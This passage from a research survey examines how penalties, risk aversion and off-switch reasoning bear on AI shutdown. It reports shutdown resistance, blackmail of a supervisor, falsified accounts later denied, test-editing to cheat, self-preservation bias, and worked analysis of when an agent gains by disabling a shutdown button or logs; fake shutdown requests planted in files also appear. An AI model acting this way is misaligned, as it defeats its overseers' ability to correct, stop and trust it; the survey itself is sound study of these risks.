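In a Lunar Lander test of RLIF and RIFT, a supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, but RLIF did so by keeping the lander away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. When the supervisor also stopped some descents that an expert would make, RIFT found a slower approach that neither the expert nor the starting policy had used, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

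The table gives success rates under unreliable supervision. RLIF's results varied widely between runs, so small differences in its column mean little.

| Fault in the supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (two sets of runs) | 62% and 66% | 99% |
| Stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 90% of the steps it should stop | 45% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
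| False alarms in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| False alarms in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF did very badly when stops came late, because the penalty then fell on actions that had little to do with the mistake. RIFT handled every condition except very frequent false alarms, which cut runs short and left the agent with little experience of their later stages.

RIFT's advantage comes from the starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed the success rate. All the supervisors were simulated, so the figures don't reflect how inconsistent real people are.

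A lander that never approaches the ground is useless but arguably safe. SAILR would be less likely to produce one, because its agent also earns reward for the task and would lose that reward by hovering. A different Lunar Lander test is more worrying for safety. The supervisor in that test reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion, and when RIFT failed, the agent crashed into the ground even though it had satisfied the supervisor.

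Training code can also add an unintended penalty for stops by recording them as true endings. Pronovost and colleagues ran RIFT this way with no penalty for interventions. The policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, when it should have stayed as it was. The agent also loses its future reward when a stop is recorded this way, so for the drone on the high path an intended penalty of 1 is in effect about 101. The paper's remedy is to keep bootstrapping past the stop, as with an artificial time limit, so that only the chosen penalty counts. Other training methods go further and make learning ignore interruptions.

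### When the penalty teaches safety

The drone can show what an intervention has to get right. Suppose a low step gains it 1 point over a high step, after allowing for what it might lose in a crash. The operator corrects the drone on a fraction h of low steps and, by mistake, on a fraction m of high ones. Each correction subtracts c points and the flight continues. The drone then does best to fly high if

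c(h − m) > 1.

If the operator corrects 90% of the low steps (h = 0.9) and wrongly corrects 10% of the high ones (m = 0.1), the penalty c has to exceed 1.25. If the operator catches only half the low steps and wrongly corrects 40% of the high ones, c has to exceed 10. No penalty works if h and m are equal. If the operator corrects safe flying more often than dangerous flying, a heavier penalty makes the drone fly more dangerously.

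This assumes that the drone can change how often the operator corrects it only by flying high. Suppose it can also fly low behind a row of trees, where the detour loses 0.3 points per step and the operator corrects it no more often than on the high path. Flying behind the trees is then better than flying high by 0.7 points per step, whatever the penalty c is, so no penalty makes the drone fly high. It flies low in the open if c is below 0.375, and low behind the trees if c is above that.

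So a penalty on interventions teaches safety to the extent that the supervisor intervenes when and only when there is danger, and the agent can avoid interventions only by being safe. The agent in Road Runner found a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognise, and Balogh's learner removed its supervisor. Penalising a language model for behaviour that a monitor detects can likewise teach it to hide that behaviour.

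SAILR's surrogate problem would be especially vulnerable to this kind of blind spot. It scores an intervention −c and a real failure 0, so at the same point in a run the agent would score better by crashing unnoticed than by being corrected. A separate penalty for crashing would still apply behind the trees. With a 1% chance of a crash per step, an extra penalty above about 70 would make the hidden route worse than the high path. But unless the drone can practise in a simulator or learn from other drones' accidents, it can learn about that penalty only by crashing, which the operator was there to prevent.

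## Would a risk-averse agent accept its overseers' control?

Penalties for crashes and corrections apply only to events that a designer has listed or a supervisor notices. Some researchers propose instead to train the agent to be averse to risk in general, so that it turns down dangerous gambles nobody listed, including trying to escape human control.

### A wage in place of a penalty

The main proposal is *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought and co-written by Thornley. It concerns an AI with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. Such an AI has little to lose by rebelling, so Forethought suggests paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money largely as it likes. But if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, its developers would have to offer it more than half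 of the universe.

Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the discounted value of its future pay, and a larger α means more risk aversion. This is the exponential utility that researchers use as a training criterion for returns, applied here to the AI's own resources.

With α = 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 has a utility of 0.98, and the whole universe has a utility of almost exactly 1. A takeover attempt that succeeds half the time, and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

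0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds once x reaches about $394. For an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if the AI gives payment a probability p and takeover a probability s, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − s)).

With s at 50%, this is $81 when p is 90% and $622 when p is 50.1%. If p is no higher than s, no offer is large enough.

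A ruin penalty doesn't limit how much a gamble can be worth. Suppose the drone, whose safe future is worth 100, can take a gamble that pays W half the time and ends in a crash the other half. With a crash penalty of C, it accepts if W is above C + 200, so a large enough prize outweighs any penalty. Under the capped utility function, a prize of any size adds less than 1 to utility, and the AI prefers a slightly better than 50% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any prize, however large.

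However, the utility function has no lower bound. Losing $394 would lower the AI's utility by about 50, while gaining the universe would raise it by about 1. Where losses are possible, the AI behaves as if it had a severe ruin penalty as well as a limit on how much it values gains.

Payment won't deter an AI that is nearly certain of a successful takeover. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal that they are misaligned or help with safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AIs would then rebel only when it was too late to stop them, with no failed attempts to serve as warnings. The reply was that an AI that reveals its misalignment for money gives the same warning without the damage. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter was less sure, and suggested that such AIs might do nothing, or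 take the deals, until other AIs took over. A paid confession could also be less convincing than a real escape attempt.

Making α larger doesn't solve this, and it creates another problem. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it steals, because $10 is then worth more than half as much to it as any larger sum. There is more room to lower α. At α = 0.000001 the AI is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the offer needed to prevent a rebellion rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be affordable for a very capable AI.

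### When the overseers are the risk

One objection in online discussion of the proposal is that an optimiser trained to avoid risk will work to remove risks. Its overseers may be one of those risks, since they can shut it down, retrain it or stop its pay.

Forethought considers a version of this worry in which an AI takes over to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and one dollar buys one paperclip. The catastrophe is a future with 2,000 red paperclips, which has a utility of about −485 million. The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate, even though the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it cooperates and 10% if it rebels. An AI that has received its $394 can make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe about 98% less bad. If the AI cooperates, this reduction applies to 10.2 of the 20 percentage points and not to the other 9.8.

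The same reasoning can apply at much worse odds. Thornley discusses an AI that faces a 99% chance of catastrophe if it gives honest advice and a 50% chance if it rebels, with nothing to offset the loss if rebelling ends in catastrophe. Honest advice is still the better choice if the AI has at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" some of what it values, for instance by making paperclips early.

This answer assumes that the AI can spend its pay before or during the catastrophe. If the catastrophe it fears is its own shutdown, and shutdown also cancels its pay, it has nothing to soften the loss. In the example, the only effect of rebelling would then be to halve the risk, so the AI would rebel.

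Forethought acknowledges that an AI that is risk-averse about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because following it would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. Such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. The report therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. Forethought is less worried that an AI would take over to make the future more predictable. In the report's example, where a takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of unpredictability raises the necessary payment from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

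In the proposal, shutdown serves mainly as a deterrent. Developers would probably shut down an AI that spent its money suspiciously, and a risk-averse AI would be wary of that. But shutdown deters the AI only if the AI counts it as a loss, which also gives the AI a reason to prevent shutdowns unrelated to its conduct.

The drone example shows when risk aversion favours obedience. The drone's future is worth 100 points and a crash is worth −200. In the table, the risk-averse drone applies the same utility function to points, with α = 0.01. The middle columns show when the drone would ignore a shutdown order if ignoring it might cause a crash. The last two show how much it would give up beforehand to safely disable a shutdown button that its operator is 10% likely to press.

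| Score for shutdown | Ignores an order (risk-neutral) | Ignores an order (risk-averse) | Gives up to disable the button (risk-neutral) | Gives up to disable the button (risk-averse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, same as continuing | never | never | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | if crash risk is below 33% | if crash risk is below 9% | 10 | 16 |
| −200, same as a crash | if crash risk is below 100% | if crash risk is below 100% | 30 | 107 |

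When shutdown scores 0, obeying a shutdown order has a certain outcome and ignoring it is a gamble, so risk aversion makes the drone more obedient. Before the order comes, leaving the button working is a gamble, so risk aversion gives the drone more reason to disable it if it can do so safely. If disabling the button might cause a crash, risk aversion makes the drone less willing to try. It would accept a crash risk of at most 0.9%, compared with 3.3% for a risk-neutral drone.

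So the objection is right about agents that would lose something by being shut down and can prevent it at little risk to themselves. Forethought's main argument is about takeover attempts, which are risky for an AI because they might fail. The argument is much weaker for quiet, low-risk steps such as disabling a log or copying a file, which are more like stealing $10 than trying to take over the universe. Developers could reduce an AI's incentive to resist shutdown by promising to pay its full wage after any shutdown that wasn't for misconduct. This would work for an AI that cares only about the money, but an AI that has to keep running to spend it would still lose something.

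### Deferring because the human may know better

An agent may also accept control because its overseers know something it doesn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once for an unknown utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person permits the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, proposing it yields the larger of U and 0. Proposing is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better on average if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

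*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by it, compared with 8 in the first case.

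The result holds only if Alice's decision carries information about what she wants. Rob has no reason to welcome a random shutdown, such as one caused by a lightning strike. A robot that is sure it already knows U also has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds this too. Not deferring is sometimes the right behaviour. The 2016 paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off.

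The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even when the person it is helping is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less, although it never makes the outcome worse for them on average.

### How mistakes and risk attitudes change the result

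Neth asks what happens if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Let ε be the probability of this. In the case where Rob is fairly confident, with a range of −10 to 90, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. With the wider doubts of the first case, Rob would keep asking until Alice was wrong about 31% of the time. Deference therefore depends on how confident Rob is before asking. Neth points out that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. They now have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard.

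Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer. At ε = 2%, hearing it and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Deferring is worth slightly less, because Rob has to do as she says. An agent can therefore value information about its overseers' wishes and still refuse to let them decide.

Risk aversion of the kind Forethought recommends makes Rob more willing to defer in this example. If Rob applies the function 1 − e^(−0.05U) to Alice's utility, it asks her as long as her error rate is below about 4%, instead of 1.2%. This is because booking without asking exposes her to all the bad outcomes, which now count for more.

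Other attitudes to risk can have the opposite effect. The theorem that free information never hurts on average applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Neth argues that agents which give extra weight to the worst cases may avoid information, because it might mislead them. Suppose the hotel has a 10% chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 90% chance of being worth −40, and she answers wrongly 1% of the time. Asking leads to a good booking 9.9% of the time and a bad one 0.9% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.99 − 0.36 = 0.63, so an ordinary Rob asks. A risk-weighted Rob might start from the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of its probability:

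−40 + 0.991² × 40 + 0.099² × 10 = −0.62.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so this Rob doesn't ask. If Alice's answers were always right, asking could never lead to a bad booking, and even this Rob would ask.

An assistant that does nothing is unhelpful but harmless, whereas stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous. Say carrying on is worth 0 for certain, and stopping is worth either 10 or −40, with the same probabilities as before. A risk-weighted car would carry on without giving its passenger a say, even if the passenger was right 99% of the time. As with the drone, risk aversion supports human control when being stopped is the safe outcome, but can work against it when carrying on is the safe outcome.

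The agents in Forethought's proposal maximise expected utility, so they wouldn't avoid information for this reason. But Neth raises another doubt that could apply to them. The theorem also assumes that an agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly, but exact updating is too hard to compute in general. An agent that knows it might update badly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

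### Training models to be risk-averse

This assumes that developers can train the attitude to risk they want. They can only offer an AI small gambles in training, but a takeover would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it on hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. The best training methods raised the share of safe choices from about 2% to about 70%, which Zhang and colleagues consider too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

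In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the attitude in short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse", along with the utility function. They then trained four models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions. The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, at least in the benchmark's standard format. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

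They also tested for side effects with multiple-choice questions about the models' preferences. Scores for survival instinct rose in some of the four models and fell in others, whereas they should have risen if risk aversion generally made models want to protect themselves. Scores for power-seeking changed only modestly. Answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what the models would do if someone tried to shut them down.

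The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which appeared in all four models. If this reflects real impatience, it could make a model less inclined to give something up now to prevent a later shutdown, but it would also make promises of later payment less persuasive. Forethought suggests delaying payment for work that people can't yet evaluate, and calculates that $394 now is worth the same as about $633 in five years to an AI that discounts at 10% a year. At 50% a year, the later payment would have to be nearly $3,000.

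## What do language models do when their own termination is at stake?

Other researchers have gone beyond multiple-choice questions and told language models, partway through a task, that they are about to be shut down or replaced. This threat comes in the model's instructions after training is over, whereas the drone's ruin penalty is part of the reward it trains on. The model responds with whatever it has already learned about finishing tasks, following orders and telling stories, so it could resist for several reasons.

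### Unfinished tasks and unclear orders

In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad summarises, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

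When the experimenters told the models more clearly to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, eliminated the resistance in a similar test. Thorstad reports that they told three leading models how to shut themselves down, by asking for the next problem, and all three complied, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. BlueDot repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini and also found that clear priorities eliminated the resistance, but warned that this didn't rule out resistance in other settings.

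The DeepMind researchers also tried sending the shutdown order after the models had submitted their answers, and every model complied every time. A model that valued running for its own sake should have resisted then too. Schlatter and colleagues likewise attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks in their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

This explanation is only partly reassuring. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much as the theorems on shutdown avoidance predict, and like the drone, it doesn't need a survival instinct to do so. Unlike the drone, the model gets its task from its instructions, so another instruction can settle the conflict, but only if somebody thought to mention that conflict.

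### Shutdown requests during programming work

One maths quiz is a narrow test, so Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, developed a way to insert shutdown requests into almost any task (*ShutdownMod*, 2026). They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a random point, add a shutdown request and record what the model under test does next. They used 150 recordings of programming work, 50 from real developers' sessions and the rest from two standard benchmarks. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten cut-off points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

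The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. Separately, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The right response to these requests was to continue the task. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

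| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

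Much of the apparent resistance here may be distrust of unsigned messages. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of the requests it could check. A low rate of non-compliance isn't always a good sign, since Gemini usually stopped when asked but also stopped for most of the fake requests.

Distrust doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Across the three sets of recordings, the model said that the task came first in between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses. Some models took a warning about their computing budget as a reason to hurry, although it included an instruction to terminate immediately.

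The timing of the resistance also suggests that the models resist in order to finish the task. A model that earned something for every step it ran, as the drone does, would lose the most from an early shutdown, whereas a model trying to complete its task would have more reason to resist near the end. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's resistance rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, and more responses claimed that the work was nearly done. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, but mostly because it treated the request as less suspicious.

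In all three sets, models resisted least in response to the message that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if they resisted in order to finish the task, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But that message didn't mention terminating the model, so we would also expect less resistance if they resisted in order to survive.

These tests cover only goals that the model received in its instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model with a goal of its own from training might resist more, and that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

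### Playing a part

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people and machines that fight to survive. When threatened with termination, a model may continue a familiar story, especially in a contrived setting.

In an early study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), eight models controlled characters in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food on a grid. Each character used energy at every step and died when it had none left, but the instructions didn't tell it to survive.

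In one test, two characters stood side by side with little energy and no food nearby, and each could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When the experimenters called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from only six trials.

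In another test, experimenters told characters to fetch treasure by a route that was either safe or crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed the poison zone. A model can therefore disobey an instruction in order to avoid ruin, even if nobody has given it a ruin penalty.

But these refusals don't necessarily mean that the models put survival above the task. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always entered the poison and got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed their characters, so a character that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to set out. Also, only the character dies in this simulation, and the model keeps answering prompts.

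A better-known case from 2025 also used a fictional setting. Thorstad recounts that experimenters gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to invented emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models in that research still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement. That result is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task, but the models might have been continuing a story whose next step was obvious.

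Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured the effect of role-play. They gave seven recent models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When told to assume human-like impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700. DeepSeek accounted for many of these. When playing a human, it took the shortcut in 5 of 20 dilemmas without pressure and in 13 of 20 under a threat of shutdown.

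Some tests of hidden motives have the same weakness. For *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI could preserve itself by harming others. They asked 20 models for both the "superficial thoughts" they would show users and the "inner thoughts" nobody would know. GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. But it wrote both in the same reply, and asking for two sets of thoughts invites a model to make them different. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks.

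### Does a threat make a model more careful?

Threatening a model with termination might work like a ruin penalty and make it more careful. Lu and colleagues tested such a threat on four models, with five runs each. They had each model prepare a company's annual accounts and told it that the board would decommission and replace it if the company made consecutive losses. The company then made a profit for two years and a loss for the next three.

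All the reports were accurate in the profitable years. In the losing years, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and then 14 of the 20 runs, and often altered the raw data to match. When the experimenters asked about this afterwards, three of the four models denied it.

The threat applied to the company's losses, which the model couldn't prevent, and not to false reports. Lying was therefore its best chance of survival, as bold play is for a gambler who can't walk away. Lu and colleagues then added that the model would also be dismissed if it failed to act fairly. One model stopped faking reports, but the others still did in 100%, 80% and 20% of runs. The models had been told in their instructions that nobody monitored what they did to the raw data, so, like the drone behind the trees, they had little reason to expect the second punishment.

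This experiment had no comparison group without the threat, so some of the models might have falsified the accounts anyway. The remark about monitoring may also have given them the idea. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of whether AI agents copy themselves without permission, did compare conditions. It reports that risky behaviour increased again when the experimenters told an agent that failing its task would mean shutdown.

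Ozer and Nti ran a better-controlled test and got a different result. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A model could pass every test only by cheating, either by editing the test file or by writing code that broke the specification. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 68% of episodes without pressure and in 67% under a threat of shutdown, with 120 episodes in each condition. Telling them that they had repeatedly failed raised the rate to 86%.

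The threat made these models neither more careful nor more reckless, although criticism made them cheat more. This comparison between types of pressure was exploratory, and the planned analysis, which combined the two types, found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Clear instructions again had a much larger effect. When Ozer and Nti told seven models to follow the specification and report the conflict, none cheated in any of 280 episodes.

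Ozer and Nti's studies both included DeepSeek. The shutdown threat greatly increased DeepSeek's willingness to take shortcuts when it was imagining human fears, but had little effect on how often models cheated when writing code. Models therefore may not act under threat the way they say they would.

### A learned preference for continuing

A model could also have picked up a preference for its own continued operation during training. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tests for this indirectly by having models decide whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model decides twice with the same performance figures, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends keeping the current system when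 it is in that role and switching when it is the replacement.

Of 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. In the role of the system in use, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better.

A model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score 100% on this test even if it didn't mind being shut down. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same cases as outsiders. The models' answers as the replacement mostly agreed with their answers as outsiders, but in the most biased models, the answers as the system in use agreed much less. This suggests a particular reluctance to be replaced. However, the replacement was always better on average, so a model arguing for itself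 in that role would often give the same answer as a fair judge.

The reluctance also depended on wording. In one version of Qwen3-30B, an explicit instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. In a version that reasons at length before answering, the same instruction cut it from 33.2% to 3.2%. Describing the new system as the old model with some further training also lowered the rate in both versions. These results are consistent with a preference that competes with instructions, though a model keeping to its assigned role might behave the same way.

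Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation in three small models. Strengthening it made the models choose harmful ways to survive more often, and weakening it made them do so less often. A model would need a pattern like this to write convincingly about a character who wants to live, so finding one doesn't prove that the model itself wants to live. Prompts stressing that Qwen3-8B's mission came first and that shutdown would make it useless also raised the share of cases in which it chose the harmful option, from 8.2% to 46.4%.

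Training can produce self-preserving behaviour. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on written answers that argued against shutting it down, then tested it in 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The behaviour carried over most strongly when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons for wanting to continue. For example, as a university help-desk assistant, the model kept recommending itself when the user had asked only for a short note about an incident, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The comparison answers left out the personal reasons but still mentioned practical drawbacks of shutdown, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

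Training data can make a model resist shutdown without looking suspicious. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small, ordinary-looking datasets that would give a model one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often normal training has this effect. But a developer who checked training data only for mentions of shutdown could miss such a dataset.

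### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies a penalty for termination during training and then measures how the model responds to shutdown. De la Fuente and Conmy changed the training, but they taught the model to imitate written answers, not to learn from rewards. The other experiments mostly changed the instructions, which can show how a trained model responds to a threat but not whether a ruin penalty taught it to resist shutdown.

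A direct test would train several copies of one agent on the same tasks, each with a different penalty for failure. For some copies, the penalty would also apply when an operator stopped the run. The experimenters would then order each agent to shut down and give it both safe ways to avoid shutdown and ways that might cause a failure. The test needs both because a heavier penalty can discourage risky resistance while encouraging safe resistance, as it did for the drone that treated shutdown as a mild crash. If only the risky ways were available, the penalty would appear to solve the problem of resistance to shutdown.

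## How can training punish ruin without punishing shutdown?

To be careful and still land when told to, a drone needs an objective under which a crash loses it a lot of reward and a shutdown loses it none. Penalising crashes isn't enough, because a drone that scores 0 for a shutdown still loses its future reward. To remove that loss, researchers have proposed compensating the agent for it, hiding interruptions from the learning algorithm, training the agent not to compare long runs with short ones, and making shutdown the agent's goal.

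### Compensating the agent

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, credits the agent at shutdown with the reward it would have expected from continuing. The drone that receives 100 for landing is an example, as long as the credit drops to −49 in the bad weather, when the expected reward for flying on is also −49. The penalty for crashing stays the same, and shutting down is as good for the drone as flying on.

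A designer can approximate the credit with the algorithm's own value estimate, as in the correction for artificial time limits. The estimate has to be accurate, because if the drone receives 90 points when continuing is worth 100, training still favours avoiding shutdown by 10 points.

Even an exact credit gives the drone no reason to keep its receiver working. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a related failure. Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, so they make long-term investments even when they are unlikely to run long enough to benefit.

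Suppose the drone can spend ten steps calibrating its camera, earning nothing, and then earn 1.5 per step instead of 1. Calibrating is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 150, or about 136, while continuing to fly without calibrating is worth 100. If the operator is certain to land the drone after five steps, calibrating is useless because it won't be finished. A compensated drone calibrates anyway, because the credit includes the reward it would have earned later.

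### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong suggested in 2016 that the learning algorithm should ignore interruptions. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward because it is more important. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it back in. These interruptions may teach the robot to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it out of the rain.

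Whether it does depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of going outside. Suppose that fetching a box earns 10, sorting earns 6, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Two common algorithms use these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

SARSA: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

SARSA uses the next action actually taken, which is the forced return when the person intervenes. It therefore averages 10 and 0, values a trip outside at 5 (ignoring discounting), and learns to sort. Q-learning uses the best action available, which is still to fetch the box, so it values the trip at 10 and keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong also modified SARSA to use the action the robot would have picked without the intervention.

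Actor-critic algorithms such as A2C also learn from what actually happened. In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, in a small grid world. A2C learned to resist shutdown, while Rainbow allowed it.

Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the data record it as a forced action. If the code instead records the interruption as the end of a run, there is no next action and the target is just the reward, so Q-learning also values the trip at 5. The robot must also complete some trips, because if the person stopped every one, it could not learn from experience what fetching a box earns.

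Safe interruptibility has a drawback when interruptions prevent ruin. If rain would destroy the robot but the person always stops it in time, the robot never incurs the ruin penalty. Its algorithm also ignores the interruptions, so it never learns to avoid rain and will walk into it when nobody is there to stop it. Penalising interruptions could teach the robot to stay inside, but could also teach it to avoid the person. A designer could separate these two effects by recording rescues as evidence of danger and all other stops as forced actions.

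### Neutrality about the length of a run

Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume that the agent can compare any two runs. Thornley proposes training agents that don't meet this assumption because they have preferences only between runs of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

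People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A large enough improvement to the mint would make most people prefer it to pistachio, but a POST agent never prefers a long run to a short one, however much the long run is improved.

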